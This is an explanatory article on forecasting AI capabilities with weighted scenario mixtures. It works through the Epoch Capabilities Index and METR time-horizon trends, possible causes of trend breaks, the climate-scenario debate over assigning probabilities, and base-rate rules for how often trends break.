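# Forecasting AI capabilities with weighted scenarios when the trend may break

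## What a weighted scenario forecast is, and when one trend line is not enough

A weighted scenario forecast combines several assumptions about the future, each with its own probability, into one probability distribution. Forecasters use it to estimate future AI capabilities when they doubt that progress will continue at its present pace. The more common method, the trend forecast, fits a curve to past measurements and extends it.

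*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI, gives a typical trend forecast. It puts the results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) on a single scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend takes the best score from 2.65 units, for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, to about 4.4 by October 2028. The paper calls this forecast naive, because a line fitted to dates and scores doesn't account for what raises the scores. Slower growth in the computing power used for training could flatten the line, and AI systems that help with AI research could steepen it.

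A scaling law ties performance to inputs instead of dates. It is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to such things as the amount of data and computing power ("compute") that go into its training. Ho and colleagues fitted a simple one, in which capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute added about 0.39 units. Better algorithms raise b. A forecaster who uses the scaling law instead of a trend over time still has to forecast F and b, whose future values are uncertain.

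Both methods go wrong after a trend break, or regime change, which is a lasting change in the rate or shape of a trend, such as two years of disappointing models. A single disappointing model is just scatter around the trend. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, September 2024, and extended a line from the data up to then. The line was slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had just arrived.

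A weighted forecast starts from scenarios, which are stated assumptions about how progress will go, such as "the present rate continues". For each scenario, the forecaster assumes it holds and writes down a probability distribution for the quantity being forecast. This distribution is the scenario's component. Each component gets a weight, which is its share in the combined forecast, or mixture. If only one of the scenarios can hold, each weight is the probability that its scenario does.

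In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners not to debate precise probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for an unlikely attack if it would be grave enough. This advice is sound for listing contingencies, but it doesn't help someone who has to divide a budget among them or wants to check afterwards whether the forecast was good.

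### Two measures of progress

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon. This is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks and tests the AI system on the same tasks. According to METR's figures, as Epoch listed them at the end of 2025, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a time horizon of about 5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 4 hours 49 minutes, but with an uncertainty interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The horizon has grown exponentially, so forecasters fit their lines to its logarithm and describe its growth in doubling times.

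The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which Epoch computes from many benchmarks with the method of Ho and colleagues. The method works because no single benchmark covers the whole range: an early model scores nothing on the hardest tests, and a late one gets nearly everything right on the easiest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

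Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a shallow slope, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles with a steeper slope, it needs about 13. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results alone. It doesn't use release dates or compute, so a steady rise in the ECI over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

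Epoch AI set the index's scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. At the index's launch, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that a gap of 8 points is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

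*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the size of a step on any such scale comes from modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in cleverness as the step from 85 to 100. This matters little for a forecast of the ECI itself, which can be checked against a later ECI score. But it is a reason to be careful with phrases like "twice the rate", which mean only twice as many points a year.

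### The mixture formula

Write y for the quantity to forecast, pᵢ(y) for the component of scenario i, and wᵢ for its weight, with the weights adding up to one. The mixture is

p(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(y)

One can picture it as a draw in two stages. A lottery first picks a scenario, with the weights as its odds, and then a value of y comes out of that scenario's component. If component i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the mixture's mean is the weighted average of the means:

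μ = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ

Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, has two parts:

σ² = Σᵢ wᵢ σᵢ² + Σᵢ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ)²

The sum with σᵢ² is the spread within components, which is how uncertain y would remain if we knew which scenario would hold. The sum with (μᵢ − μ)² is the disagreement between components, which measures how far apart the scenarios' mean forecasts are. It is zero only when every scenario with any weight has the same mean. A forecast from one trend line is the special case in which a single scenario has all the weight, so the disagreement is zero.

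### A worked example

The example below is an illustration. Its weights come from no survey or model, and their only purpose is to make the arithmetic visible.

The task on 11 December 2025 is to forecast the frontier ECI, the highest score of any released model, for 3 September 2026, which is 266 days (0.73 years) later. Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 puts the frontier on the starting date at 155.07, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, with a 90% interval from 153.0 to 157.2. Someone forecasting at the time would have started from a slightly lower score. Epoch refits all the scores when new results come in, and the top score in its edition with data to December 2025 was 153.99, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. The difference is about a month of progress.

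Two of the four rates come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which fitted two joined line segments to the frontier. The slope was 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 (13 to 18) after it. The example rounds these to 8 and 15. The other two rates, 2 for the stall and 30 for the doubled rate, are round numbers chosen for the example. Every component is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.

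| Scenario | ECI points a year | Mean for 3 September 2026 | Weight | Growth of the time horizon, at 5 points a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 2 | 156.5 | 10% | ×1.2 |
| Return to the rate before April 2024 | 8 | 160.9 | 25% | ×2.2 |
| Present rate | 15 | 166.0 | 50% | ×4.6 |
| Doubled rate | 30 | 177.0 | 15% | ×21 |

The last column converts the points into the length of tasks that AI systems can manage, which is easier to picture, if the rough correspondence from the index's launch still holds. In less than nine months, that length would hardly increase under a stall and would grow about twentyfold at the doubled rate.

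The mixture's mean is 165.4, only 0.6 points below the present-rate forecast of 166.0, because the slower scenarios and the faster one nearly cancel out. The two methods therefore give almost the same single best guess.

The standard deviation, however, rises from 3 for the single trend to 6.5 for the weighted forecast. The spread within scenarios contributes 9 to the variance (the square of 3) and the spread between them contributes 33.2, for a total of 42.2. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from not knowing which scenario will hold. The doubled rate has a weight of only 15% but accounts for about 60% of the 33.2, because it lies so far from the other scenarios and the formula squares the distance.

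The single trend gives about a 2% chance of a score above 172, while the mixture gives about 15%. For a score below 160, the chances are 2% and 19%. The mixture also has a large hump around 166 and a small one at 177, and a score of 173 is less likely than one of 177. Reporting only "165.4 plus or minus 6.5" would hide this shape.

### What the error bars leave out

Epoch AI publishes a good error bar, and the way Epoch computes it explains how even a careful one can be much too small. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models runs through the frontier models of September 2024 to June 2026, rises by 14 points a year, and reaches 165.3 on 3 September 2026. The 90% prediction interval is 162.0 to 170.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.7, close to the 3 in the example.

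To calculate the interval, Epoch fits a straight line to the frontier in each of 500 resampled versions of the ECI scores. It then adds the scatter of models around each line and averages the 500 distributions. The interval therefore allows for errors in the scores, uncertainty about the slope, and the ordinary unevenness of model releases. In form, it is a mixture of 500 equally weighted components. But each component extends a straight line past the last data point at its fitted slope, so none includes a change in the trend.

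So the interval is a fair estimate of where the next frontier model will land if the line continues, but a forecaster who fears a trend break doubts that the line will continue. Three of the example's four scenarios have means outside Epoch's interval, and the example's mixture puts only about 52% of the probability in the range from 162.0 to 170.8.

Even if more data of the same kind and better benchmarks removed all the scatter within the components, the mixture's standard deviation would only fall from 6.5 to 5.8. Evidence about which scenario is coming true would reduce it far more, because a forecaster who became certain of any one of them would return to a standard deviation of 3. The extra width comes from ignorance about the course of progress, not from noise in the measurements.

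Even drawing the trend as a straight line is partly a choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curve shapes and found that several bending curves also fit the data well, and Epoch concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. Such curves lie close together over the range of the data but diverge beyond it, in the period being forecast.

### When a single line will do

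For short forecasts the mixture is hardly worth the labour. Scatter around the trend is about the same size next month as next year, whereas scenarios with different rates draw further apart every day. With the example's rates and weights, the variance after t years is

σ² = 9 + 62.3 t²

After one month the standard deviation is 3.1, so the single line's 3 is close enough. The spread between the scenarios equals the scatter after about four and a half months. After two years the standard deviation is 16, more than five times the single line's figure. These figures apply if each new rate starts on the first day and then holds. If a break came halfway through, the scenarios would have less time to separate, and the spread between them would be smaller.

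The weights also matter, though less than one might expect. If a forecaster gives the present rate 90%, the stall 2%, the slower rate 5% and the doubled rate 3%, the standard deviation on 3 September 2026 is 4.0, still a third larger than the single trend's. The forecaster would have to be even more confident that the present rate will hold to justify the single trend's narrow error bars over nine months.

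Width has a cost, however, since a forecast that spreads its probability thinly gives less of it to whatever happens. Forecasters settle the account with the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome; higher is better. For a quantity like the ECI, which can take any value on a continuous scale, the probability density at the outcome takes the place of the probability. Three possible outcomes of the example give these scores, in natural logarithms:

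| ECI on 3 September 2026 | Single trend (present rate) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 161 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| 166 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| 177 | −8.7 | −3.9 |

If the present rate continues, the mixture's log score is slightly lower than the single trend's. It is slightly higher if progress slows to its earlier rate, and nearly 5 higher if the rate doubles, which means that the mixture gave the outcome over a hundred times the density. The present-rate component makes up half of the mixture, so the mixture's density is never less than half that of the single trend. Its log score can therefore be at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) lower, but there is no similar limit on how much higher it can be.

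But the mixture protects only against outcomes close to one of its scenarios. If the actual score were 190, 13 points above the mean of the doubled-rate component, the mixture's log score would be about −13. Moving all the weight to the doubled rate would raise it only to −11.

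## Listing the scenarios: what could slow, stop or speed up the trend

The worked example used round numbers, but the scenarios in a real forecast need a better basis. They usually come from mechanisms that could slow, stop or speed up progress. For each mechanism, a forecaster wants to estimate when it could start to act and how much it would change the rate of progress. The timing matters because a shortage of electricity in 2030, for example, is no reason to expect a low score next year.

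### Slower growth of compute

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), a paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the compute used to train the largest AI models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Chip performance per dollar improves by only about 30% a year, so the cost of a leading model's training compute rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024. Another five years at that pace would multiply the cost by 172.

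So far, companies have kept investing. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 Goldman Sachs projection that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026 combined. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have since planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 alone (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Part of that pays for running models rather than training them.

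Power is the most likely physical limit. If the present trend continues, the largest training run of 2030 would use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and about 6 gigawatts of electricity. In 2024, when Epoch AI made this estimate, all the data centres in the United States together drew about 20 gigawatts. Hobbs and colleagues expect power to begin slowing the growth of training runs around 2030, with chip production and data starting to slow it at about the same time or slightly later.

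Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what such a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They make the time horizon Y depend on training compute C, multiplied by a factor A for the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute of their own, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms improve, and λ how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run the algorithms improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows. If training and experimental compute grow in step, the result is

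growth of Y = ε (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for each 1% of extra training compute. Growth here means growth of the logarithm, so halving it turns a fourfold yearly increase into a twofold one. As long as ε is constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and the compute varies. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how well each model's compute matched its size and training data. They estimated ε at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute gives 2.8 times the time horizon. But the curve flattens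 a little among the largest models, the comparison covers only two families, and the researchers don't call the evidence decisive.

The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, as *The Information* reported it in September 2025, and extends its final growth rate. Compute then stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after 2028. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% success comes seven years late instead of two.

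These delays depend heavily on how fast the horizon grows before the slowdown begins. METR counts a month as about 167 working hours, a little over five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches a month in November 2028, after the slowdown has begun. If it doubles every four months, it gets there in August 2027, too early for the slowdown to delay it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) similarly warns that long-range forecasts are far more sensitive to the doubling rate than to the present horizon. It started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, assumed a doubling every 218 days, and reached a month after about 4.8 years. Doubling o1's starting horizon would have shortened that wait by seven months, while halving the doubling time would have shortened it by 2.4 years.

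If compute grows more slowly, the effect on the trend depends on whether better algorithms need more compute. In its paper, METR expects compute limits to slow the time horizon's growth only somewhat, because companies will invest more in algorithms instead. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because it assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute alone. Even when they add a growing number of human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

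The formula from Ho and colleagues, C = k log F + b, gives the slowdown at the other extreme, where algorithms keep improving at the same rate even if the growth of compute halves. A fourfold yearly increase in compute adds about 0.23 of the 0.55 units a year that the best models gained, and better algorithms add the rest. Halving the growth of compute would therefore slow progress by only a fifth. In the worked example, the present rate of 15 ECI points a year would fall to about 12. If the algorithms depend fully on compute, it would fall to 7.5, close to the rate before April 2024. Hobbs and colleagues cite analyses on both sides of the question of whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. One found that the most important recent innovations do little for small models, and another found that limits on compute would not dramatically slow the search for better algorithms.

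### Falling returns and new sources of progress

Compute could also keep growing but yield smaller gains in capability. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged $150 per million output tokens (fragments of words), against $10 for the older GPT-4o. Users who compared answers on the LMArena website did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. But both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 did substantially better than their predecessors on benchmarks, and a user with everyday questions may not notice a gain in difficult mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues leave open whether the gains from compute are shrinking, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute went into GPT-5. They also note that the web grows more slowly than the training sets of the leading models, although video, audio and machine-made data add to the supply.

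In the formula from Ho and colleagues, falling returns mean a smaller k. Halving k has the same effect as halving the growth of compute, which is to lower the rate from 15 points a year to about 12 if algorithms keep improving as before. Unlike a power shortage, falling returns can't be tied to a date and could begin with any new generation of models.

New ideas can speed up the trend, but most only keep it going. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was the biggest single invention of those years but accounts for only a little over a tenth of the gain. Breaking the trend takes a larger advance, and the recent example is reasoning training. Developers reward a model for step-by-step work that reaches correct answers, mostly on problems whose answers are easy to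 check, and let it use more compute on each answer. In Epoch AI's fit, the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024. That is some months before the first reasoning models, so either the date is imprecise or reasoning training was not the whole cause.

This break is a problem for the compute model. If the time horizon sped up along with the ECI, the model implies that compute growth should have nearly doubled too, and nothing in the figures above suggests that it did. The proportionality that Whitfill and colleagues derive may still hold between breaks, but it does not help predict them.

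New drivers of progress can also run out. OpenAI claimed that it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Hobbs and colleagues expected such growth to reach the limit of available training compute in 2026 and then slow to about fourfold a year. Epoch's trend line through the models up to June 2026 still rises by 14 points a year. If that growth in compute has slowed, the effect on the index has been small or very recent.

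Continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills during use, is one candidate for the next driver. AI systems mostly imitate it with long inputs, stored notes and retraining. Nobody can predict when such a discovery will happen, so a forecaster has to assign it a probability for each year. The near-doubling of 2024 is the obvious guide to how large its effect would be, though a single case is weak evidence.

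### AI systems that speed up AI research

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts substantial automation of AI research once the time horizon reaches tens of hours. Twenty hours is about two doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, it would reach twenty hours between the summer of 2026 and early 2027, long before any power shortage.

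Trials of coding assistants have found opposite effects on developers' speed. At Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers with an assistant completed tasks at a 26% higher rate. In another trial, experienced developers working in their own area of expertise were about 20% slower with an assistant but believed they were faster. Hobbs and colleagues, who report both results, call the reasons for the difference an open research question. The trials tested tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about a laboratory at the end of 2026. The second trial is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much time they save.

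Faster coding also doesn't translate directly into faster progress, because experiments need compute. The version of the compute model that includes researchers allows a rough calculation. Whitfill and colleagues give labour an exponent of about 0.67 in the production of algorithms and use a growth rate of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff. If compute quadruples every year, research labour, human and artificial together, would have to grow about 45-fold every year to double the growth rate of the time horizon. If it grew tenfold every year, the time horizon would grow about 55% faster.

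The calculation assumes that labour can replace compute as smoothly as the formula allows. The 45-fold figure is too low if laboratories can't get around the shortage of experiments, and too high if AI researchers learn to get more out of each experiment. In the main version of the model, extra labour has no effect, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until AI systems can drive progress without more compute. Forecasters who expect such a feedback loop often use superexponential curves, whose doubling time gets shorter.

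### Pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, so the list of scenarios should now include a deliberate pause. Most pauses would be hard to see in the data. If the trend is 15 ECI points a year, two weeks without progress would leave capabilities 0.6 points below it, far less than the ordinary scatter of about 3 points. Six months without progress would leave them 7.5 points below, which would be easy to see.

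A pause delays the trend but need not change its slope. If work resumes at the old rate, the new trend line runs parallel to the old one. A laboratory that pauses may even make up some of the lost time, since it keeps its chips and its researchers can go on thinking during the pause.

A pause at one laboratory affects the frontier ECI only if that laboratory is in the lead, and only until a rival overtakes its last model. A stall of a year or more would require all the leading laboratories to stop, by agreement or by law. If a laboratory trains a model but doesn't release it, the index stays flat while capabilities rise.

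An acceleration makes a pause more likely, because laboratories and governments have the most reason to stop when progress is alarmingly fast. A forecaster who raises the probability of an acceleration should therefore also raise the probability of an acceleration that ends in a pause.

### Measures that break

Sometimes only the measure stops moving. Under the formula that connects capability with benchmark scores, a gain that lifts a score from 50% to 73% lifts a score of 95% only to 98%. The designers of BIG-Bench Hard, a test of reasoning, chose tasks on which language models had done badly, and AI systems have since reached its ceiling. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best systems went from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared its hardest tier saturated, according to the technology site QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI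 mathematics has fallen!*

An index of many benchmarks stays useful longer than a single benchmark, but only while someone keeps writing harder tests. Hobbs and colleagues stop their projections of task length at one month because they assume the measure is no longer useful beyond that. Scores can also rise without any gain in ability if a benchmark's questions end up in the training data.

A forecaster can look at harder tests of the same skill to find out whether progress has stopped or the original test has saturated. If scores on the harder tests are still rising, the original test no longer tracks progress. Saturation is a scenario like any other when the forecast is about the score itself, but it is a reason to change the measure when the forecast is about what AI systems can do.

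### From mechanisms to scenarios

The table converts the mechanisms into ECI points, starting from 15 a year. The sizes come from the rough calculations above, so they are no more certain.

| Mechanism | When it could start | Rate that follows (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute halves | About 2028 to 2030 | 7.5 to 12 |
| Returns to compute halve | With any new generation of models | About 12 |
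| New driver as strong as the break of 2024 | Any time | About 28 |
| AI speeds up AI research | 2026 or 2027 | From 15 to 30 or more |
| All leading laboratories pause for six months | Any time | 7.5 over the year of the pause |
| Benchmarks saturate | Differs by benchmark | The score flattens whatever happens |

Turning each row into a weighted scenario would be a mistake, because several of the mechanisms can act at once. Six mechanisms that each either act or don't make 64 combinations, and in some of these the effects cancel out. For example, if slower compute growth halves the rate and AI research assistants double it again, the index still rises by 15 points a year, but for different reasons.

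Weighted scenarios should therefore describe the outcome and leave the cause open. Hobbs and colleagues mostly do this. In their four classes, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and each class has several possible causes. A stall might come from a technical limit, a collapse of investment or a policy change. Each class also has a rule for projecting the length of software tasks that AI systems complete half the time, starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes. The last column of the table below gives their results for mid-2030. The other figures apply the same rules, assuming the first doubling takes seven months.

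| Class | Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Levels off at twice the starting length | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 6.8 hours | 15 hours | 27 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | One doubling every 7 months | 7.5 hours | 25 hours | 81 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 7.9 hours | 36 hours | 264 hours | Over 1 month |

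The OECD counts a day as 24 hours, so its 24 days are 576 hours of work, more than three of METR's months. Comparing the two sets of forecasts without converting the units produces an error of about two doublings.

The four classes work well for a policy paper about 2030, but they have a serious defect in a forecast of the next year or two, because forecasters can't distinguish them from the data soon enough. After one year, slowing, continuing and accelerating progress give time horizons of 6.8, 7.5 and 7.9 hours, and METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone is many times wider than that spread. The paths differ by a factor of three only after about three years. Until then, a forecaster in effect has two scenarios, a stall and the other three combined.

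The classes also omit some possibilities, as Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge. Progress could stay rapid until 2027 and then stop. It could also jump to a faster rate at once, whereas the accelerating class starts at the old rate and speeds up gradually. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about three months after GPT-5, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The accelerating path reaches only 3 hours by then, and the stalling class stops slightly below METR's estimate, though the uncertainty interval is too wide to rule any class out.

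The classes are mutually exclusive only within a single measure. In the OECD's data, the task length doubles every 2.9 months in mathematics and every 20 months in autonomous driving, so one class could hold for mathematics and another for driving.

The forecaster can avoid most of this by dividing the range of possible rates into intervals, one for each scenario. In the worked example, the boundaries could lie halfway between the four rates, at 5, 11.5 and 22.5 points a year. Every average rate over the forecast period then belongs to exactly one scenario, including the rate of a path that rises steeply and then stops. The forecaster uses the mechanisms to set the weights. For example, a power shortage in 2030 adds a good deal to the weight of slow progress in a forecast for 2032, but nothing in a forecast for 2027.

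The top interval has no upper limit, so it needs a much wider component than the one used for the doubled rate in the worked example.

Many published scenarios can't be given probabilities because they were written for a different purpose. GO-Science, the British government's science office, and the think tank CFG both wrote theirs for testing policies. GO-Science warns in *AI Scenarios 2030* that the future may combine elements of all its scenarios, and CFG chose the five in *The future of AI* partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking. Probabilities that add up to one would make no sense for scenarios that can come true together.

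### Whether to attach probabilities at all

Hobbs and colleagues call all four classes plausible but assign them no probabilities, because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. But they also report that the experts they consulted mostly expected something in line with slowing or continuing progress, which amounts to judging those outcomes more likely than the others.

Climate researchers have had this dispute too. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions and described them as ["equally valid with no assigned probabilities"](#).

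 The IPCC also declined to name a most likely or "best-guess" scenario.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001), arguing that a response to global warming has to begin with an assessment of how likely it is. Two months later, in the same journal, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) called for research into all the potential outcomes instead of guesses at the most likely ones. Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument of Schneider and others that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers inevitably will, without the techniques that experts have for controlling well-known biases.

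It is hard to deny that people who use scenarios supply their own weights. In *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios*, Dessai and Hulme chose their own probability distributions for the key variables so that they could assess climate policies by simulation. Even a minister who never writes down a number gives a scenario almost no weight by spending nothing to prepare for it.

Weighting all scenarios equally isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how the writers happened to divide them. The IPCC's scenarios formed four families and six groups, and three of the groups belonged to one family, A1. A1 gets 25% if the families are weighted equally and 50% if the groups are. In the worked example, equal weights would raise the standard deviation from 6.5 to 8.2 and, if the present rate continued, lower the log score from −2.6 to −3.2.

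But Schneider's argument shows only that someone will choose the weights, not that experts choose them better. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the experts the OECD consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, make the most careful case against consensus probabilities. They call uncertainty "deep" when people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values at stake. Under deep uncertainty, experts' probabilities may describe the world badly, and decision-makers will believe the ones that suit their politics. Readers also tend to treat any published distribution as a fact about the future, which the essay calls the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, a term from the philosopher Whitehead.

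The harm from false precision depends on which number the reader uses. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example should have moved ten percentage points of weight from the present rate to the doubled rate. That change raises the mean by only 1.1 points, but it raises the chance of a score above 172 from 15% to 25%. Almost all of the error in the weight carries over to the tail probability, which is what a safety planner cares about. The warning about false precision is therefore justified exactly where the forecast is most useful, but it supports publishing a range of weights more than publishing none.

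Lempert and colleagues would instead start with the policy, looking for a strategy that does reasonably well in many scenarios. They then ask how probable the bad cases would have to be before another strategy became better. For example, a safeguard might cost $1 million and prevent a $20 million loss if progress accelerates. It pays for itself, on average, if the probability of acceleration is above 5%. Someone who thinks the probability is between 10% and 30% can buy it without settling on a figure. The method still needs probability judgements, but often only rough ones. Lempert and colleagues admit that the approach is also subjective, because an analyst has to choose the models, ranges and strategies.

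Unweighted scenarios are more useful for making decisions than for forecasting. A statement that four outcomes are all plausible remains true whichever of them happens, so nobody can score it or learn from its errors. This hardly matters for emissions in 2100, because the forecasters won't live to see the result, but they can check a forecast of the frontier ECI in nine months. A single result can't show whether a weight should have been 25% or 40%, but a series of such forecasts can, so Schneider's side has the better argument here.

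A pause is the exception, because the forecast's readers may be the people who decide whether it happens. A government deciding whether to order a pause can't use a combined forecast that already gives the pause a weight. It needs one forecast that assumes it orders the pause and another that assumes it doesn't.

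## Weights from precedent: how often technology trends break

The simplest way to weight a trend break is to count how often similar trends have broken before. The forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and divides the number of breaks by the total number of years across all the trends. For example, if twenty trends cover ten years each and there are ten breaks among them, the yearly chance of a break is 10/200, or 5%.

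A scenario's weight applies to the whole forecast period, so the forecaster has to convert the yearly chance. If the chance h is the same every year, the chance of at least one break in t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t

If a trend has a 5% chance of breaking each year, it has about a 10% chance of breaking within two years and a 40% chance within ten. That chance is the total weight to divide among the scenarios in which the present rate doesn't last.

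### Laplace's rule and the length of a step

The record for AI itself is short. Many people date the present era of scaling from 2019, and by the end of 2025 the trend had broken once, around April 2024. One break in seven years gives a chance of about 14% a year, but the same calculation at the start of 2024 would have given an implausible chance of zero.

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician who applied it to the chance of another sunrise, avoids the zero. After k breaks in n steps, the chance of a break in the next step is

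(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every step has the same unknown chance of a break, and that before any data are seen, all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely. In effect, it adds two imaginary steps to the record, one with a break and one without. If one of seven yearly steps had a break, the estimated chance of a break in the next year is 2/9, or 22%.

The same seven years contain 84 monthly steps, which puts the chance of a break in the next month at 2/86, or 2.3%. If that chance stays constant, the chance of a break within a year is about 25%. Strictly, each month without a break should lower the chance for the following month, which reduces the yearly chance to 23%.

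The answers are close only because seven years of data outweigh the starting assumption. Before there are any data, the rule gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first step, however long the step is. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. In 1956, when AI research began, the rule would have given AGI an 83% chance of arriving within ten years with two-year steps, 91% with one-year steps and 99% with one-month steps.

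Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, got rid of the steps. They assumed that events arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and chose a starting assumption about the rate that is the same in any unit of time. After k breaks in T years, the chance of no break in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^−(k+1)

For one break observed in seven years, Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a 23% chance of another within a year and 66% within five. They warn that the rule, like Laplace's, overestimates the chance if there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

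The formula gives an 18% chance of a break during the period of the worked example, 11 December 2025 to 3 September 2026. But a late break would hardly change the average growth rate. If growth jumped from 15 ECI points a year to 30, the average would exceed 22.5, the lower boundary of the doubled-rate scenario, only if the jump came in the first half. The chance of a break in the first half is about 10%, so the present rate would get a weight of about 90%, instead of the 50% in the worked example.

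That weight is too high if breaks take time to notice. Suppose a new rate shows up in the data only after six months. The forecaster then knows that the trend held for six and a half years, not seven, and it may have changed since. Allowing for this delay lowers the weight of the present rate to about 78%.

### Jumps in other technologies

Other technologies have a longer record. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. The group started from about ninety suggestions of possible sudden changes (AI Impacts, 2019).

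The group measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new record of 800 units then represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it came 95 years early. The group counted every jump of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point could not plausibly be a continuation of it.

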